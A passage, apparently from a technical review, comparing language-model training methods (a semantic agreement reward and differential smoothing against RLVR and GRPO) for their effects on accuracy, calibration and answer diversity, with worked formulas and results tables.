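2. The judge compares each pair of answers and decides whether they mean the same thing.
3. Each correct attempt earns the share of the other attempts that agree with it.
4. Each wrong attempt earns the share of the other attempts that disagree with it.
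5. The algorithm multiplies this amount by a weight λ and adds the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer.

Let c be the probability that the model gives the right answer, and w the probability that it gives a particular wrong one. The average rewards are then

1 + λc for the right answer, and λ(1 − w) for that wrong answer.

The reward for the right answer rises as the model gives it more often, so the model's answers should narrow to one on questions it usually gets right. The reward for a wrong answer falls as the model gives it more often. At λ = 1, a wrong answer that the model gives half the time gets a reward of 0.5, and one that it gives 5% of the time gets 0.95. Training therefore spreads out the wrong answers by shifting probability from common mistakes to rare ones. Ordinary RLVR doesn't have this effect because it gives both mistakes a reward of zero.

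Yu and colleagues raise λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, which becomes risky once λ exceeds 1. Suppose one of eight attempts is right and the other seven all give different wrong answers. At λ = 1.2, the right attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 1.2, so training would push the model away from the right answer. When mistakes are widely spread, this happens whenever c is below one in six. It could lower pass@k on hard questions, but Yu and colleagues don't report pass@k in their main results.

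Training with the agreement reward alone lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, from about 19% to 3% within 2,000 training examples. The formula predicts this drop when most attempts are wrong, because a varied set of mistakes then earns more reward than a rare correct answer.

Calibration improved substantially with the full reward. Confidence here is exp(−semantic entropy), or 1 divided by the effective number of different answers. It is 100% if all 16 test samples agree and about 6% if all differ. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

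| Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, semantic reward | ECE, RLVR | ECE, semantic reward | AUROC, RLVR | AUROC, semantic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | 43.0% | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8% | 32.9% | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.3% | 44.3% | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

The AUROC figures support the prediction about diversity, because confidence is calculated from the spread of answers. Llama's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.913. This means that, given a random question the model mostly gets right and another it mostly gets wrong, its answers are less spread out on the first about 91% of the time, compared with 71% before training. Although training used only HotpotQA, all three models also had lower calibration error on the other three datasets than they did after RLVR.

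Better calibration therefore came with less answer diversity on some questions and more on others. These changes could cancel out in an average over all questions. The experiments used a prompt for short, direct answers, so they don't show what happens to rationales.

### Rewarding rare correct responses

Gai and colleagues propose differential smoothing to preserve diversity among correct responses. Differential smoothing and the semantic reward both treat correct and incorrect responses differently, but they push each group in opposite directions.

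The method adjusts the advantages that GRPO calculates. It subtracts γ_p log π(y) from the advantage of a correct response y and adds γ_n log π(y) to the advantage of a wrong one. Because log-probabilities are negative, correct responses get a bonus and wrong responses get a penalty, both of which are larger for rarer responses.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The ordinary advantages are then 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The table uses γ_p = 0.03 and γ_n = 0.01, the values Gai and colleagues chose for one task.

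| Response | Log-probability | Ordinary advantage | Advantage with differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, common | −20 | 1.73 | 2.33 |
| Correct, rare | −40 | 1.73 | 2.93 |
| Wrong, common | −20 | −0.58 | −0.78 |
| Wrong, rare | −40 | −0.58 | −0.98 |

This formula reinforces rare correct responses more strongly per sample, which partly makes up for the model sampling them less often. Longer responses usually have lower probabilities, so the formula also favours long correct responses over short ones, even when both use the same method.

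If training includes a KL penalty and the bonus uses the reference model's probabilities, the optimal policy gives each correct response a probability proportional to its reference probability raised to the power 1 − γ_p/β. In the earlier example, two correct rationales had reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and ordinary RLVR at its optimum kept their ratio at 3 to 1. If γ_p is half of β, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1. If γ_p equals β, the two rationales become equally likely, and if γ_p is larger than β, the originally rarer one becomes more likely.

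Gai and colleagues tested differential smoothing on mathematics and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On five mathematics benchmarks, it scored 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than GRPO on pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points higher on pass@64. They also compared trained models with the base model over as many as 8,192 attempts. GRPO scored 9.5 points higher than the base model on one attempt but 3.8 points lower over 8,192, while differential smoothing scored 12.7 points higher on one attempt and 1.6 points higher over 8,192. Their claim of gains at every k is slightly too strong, because GRPO did marginally better than differential smoothing between 16 and 128 attempts in this comparison.

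An entropy bonus applied to all responses gave less consistent results. It lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which had an average of 1.5 correct solutions, and by 6.0% on mathematics problems, which averaged 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 1.0% and 3.4% on two versions of Countdown, which averaged 6.5 and 15.7 correct solutions. Restoring diversity therefore seems more likely to reduce accuracy when a problem has few correct solutions, though this is based on only four tasks.

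Gai and colleagues also offer a proof that differential smoothing can do at least as well as a general entropy bonus on both correctness and diversity. The printed inequality for diversity points the wrong way under their definition, probably because of a misprint. In the experiments, they infer diversity from pass@k rather than counting methods.

### Where calibration and diversity may conflict

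The semantic reward and differential smoothing are compatible for correct responses, because the first encourages a single right answer and the second encourages several ways of reaching it.

The semantic reward and differential smoothing conflict over wrong responses. The first spreads mistakes out so that disagreement between responses reveals them, while the second penalizes rare mistakes most, which favours common ones. If a model then repeats the same wrong answer more often, its agreement confidence will be too high, even if its correct rationales have become more varied. Gai and colleagues don't report calibration in their main results, so it is unknown whether this happens. One could test it by measuring semantic entropy on the problems the trained model gets wrong, or by setting γ_n to zero, which would keep the bonus for rare correct responses without the extra penalty for rare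 mistakes.

The table compares each method, including the coverage loss and weight averaging from supervised fine-tuning, with its baseline. An empty cell means the main results don't include that measurement. The last column is empty because the researchers measured distinct answers, the variety of chat responses or pass@k, but not the variety of rationales.

| Method | Baseline | Single-attempt accuracy | Pass@k | Calibration | Rationale diversity |
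|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft preference learning | DPO | Lower in mathematics, similar on multiple choice | Higher on hard problems, level or lower on others | Better on multiple choice | |
| QEMPO | RLHF | Similar | Higher at large k | | |
| Bounded DPO | DPO | Similar after one epoch, higher after several | | Slightly better after one epoch, clearly better after several | |
| Scoring-rule reward | RLVR | Lower in two models, higher in one | | Lower ECE, but also lower AUROC | |
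| Semantic reward | RLVR | Within two points | | Better | |
| Differential smoothing | GRPO | Higher | Mostly higher | | |
| Coverage loss | Ordinary SFT | Lower after several epochs | Higher at large k | | |
| Weight averaging | Late SFT checkpoint | Higher | Higher | | |
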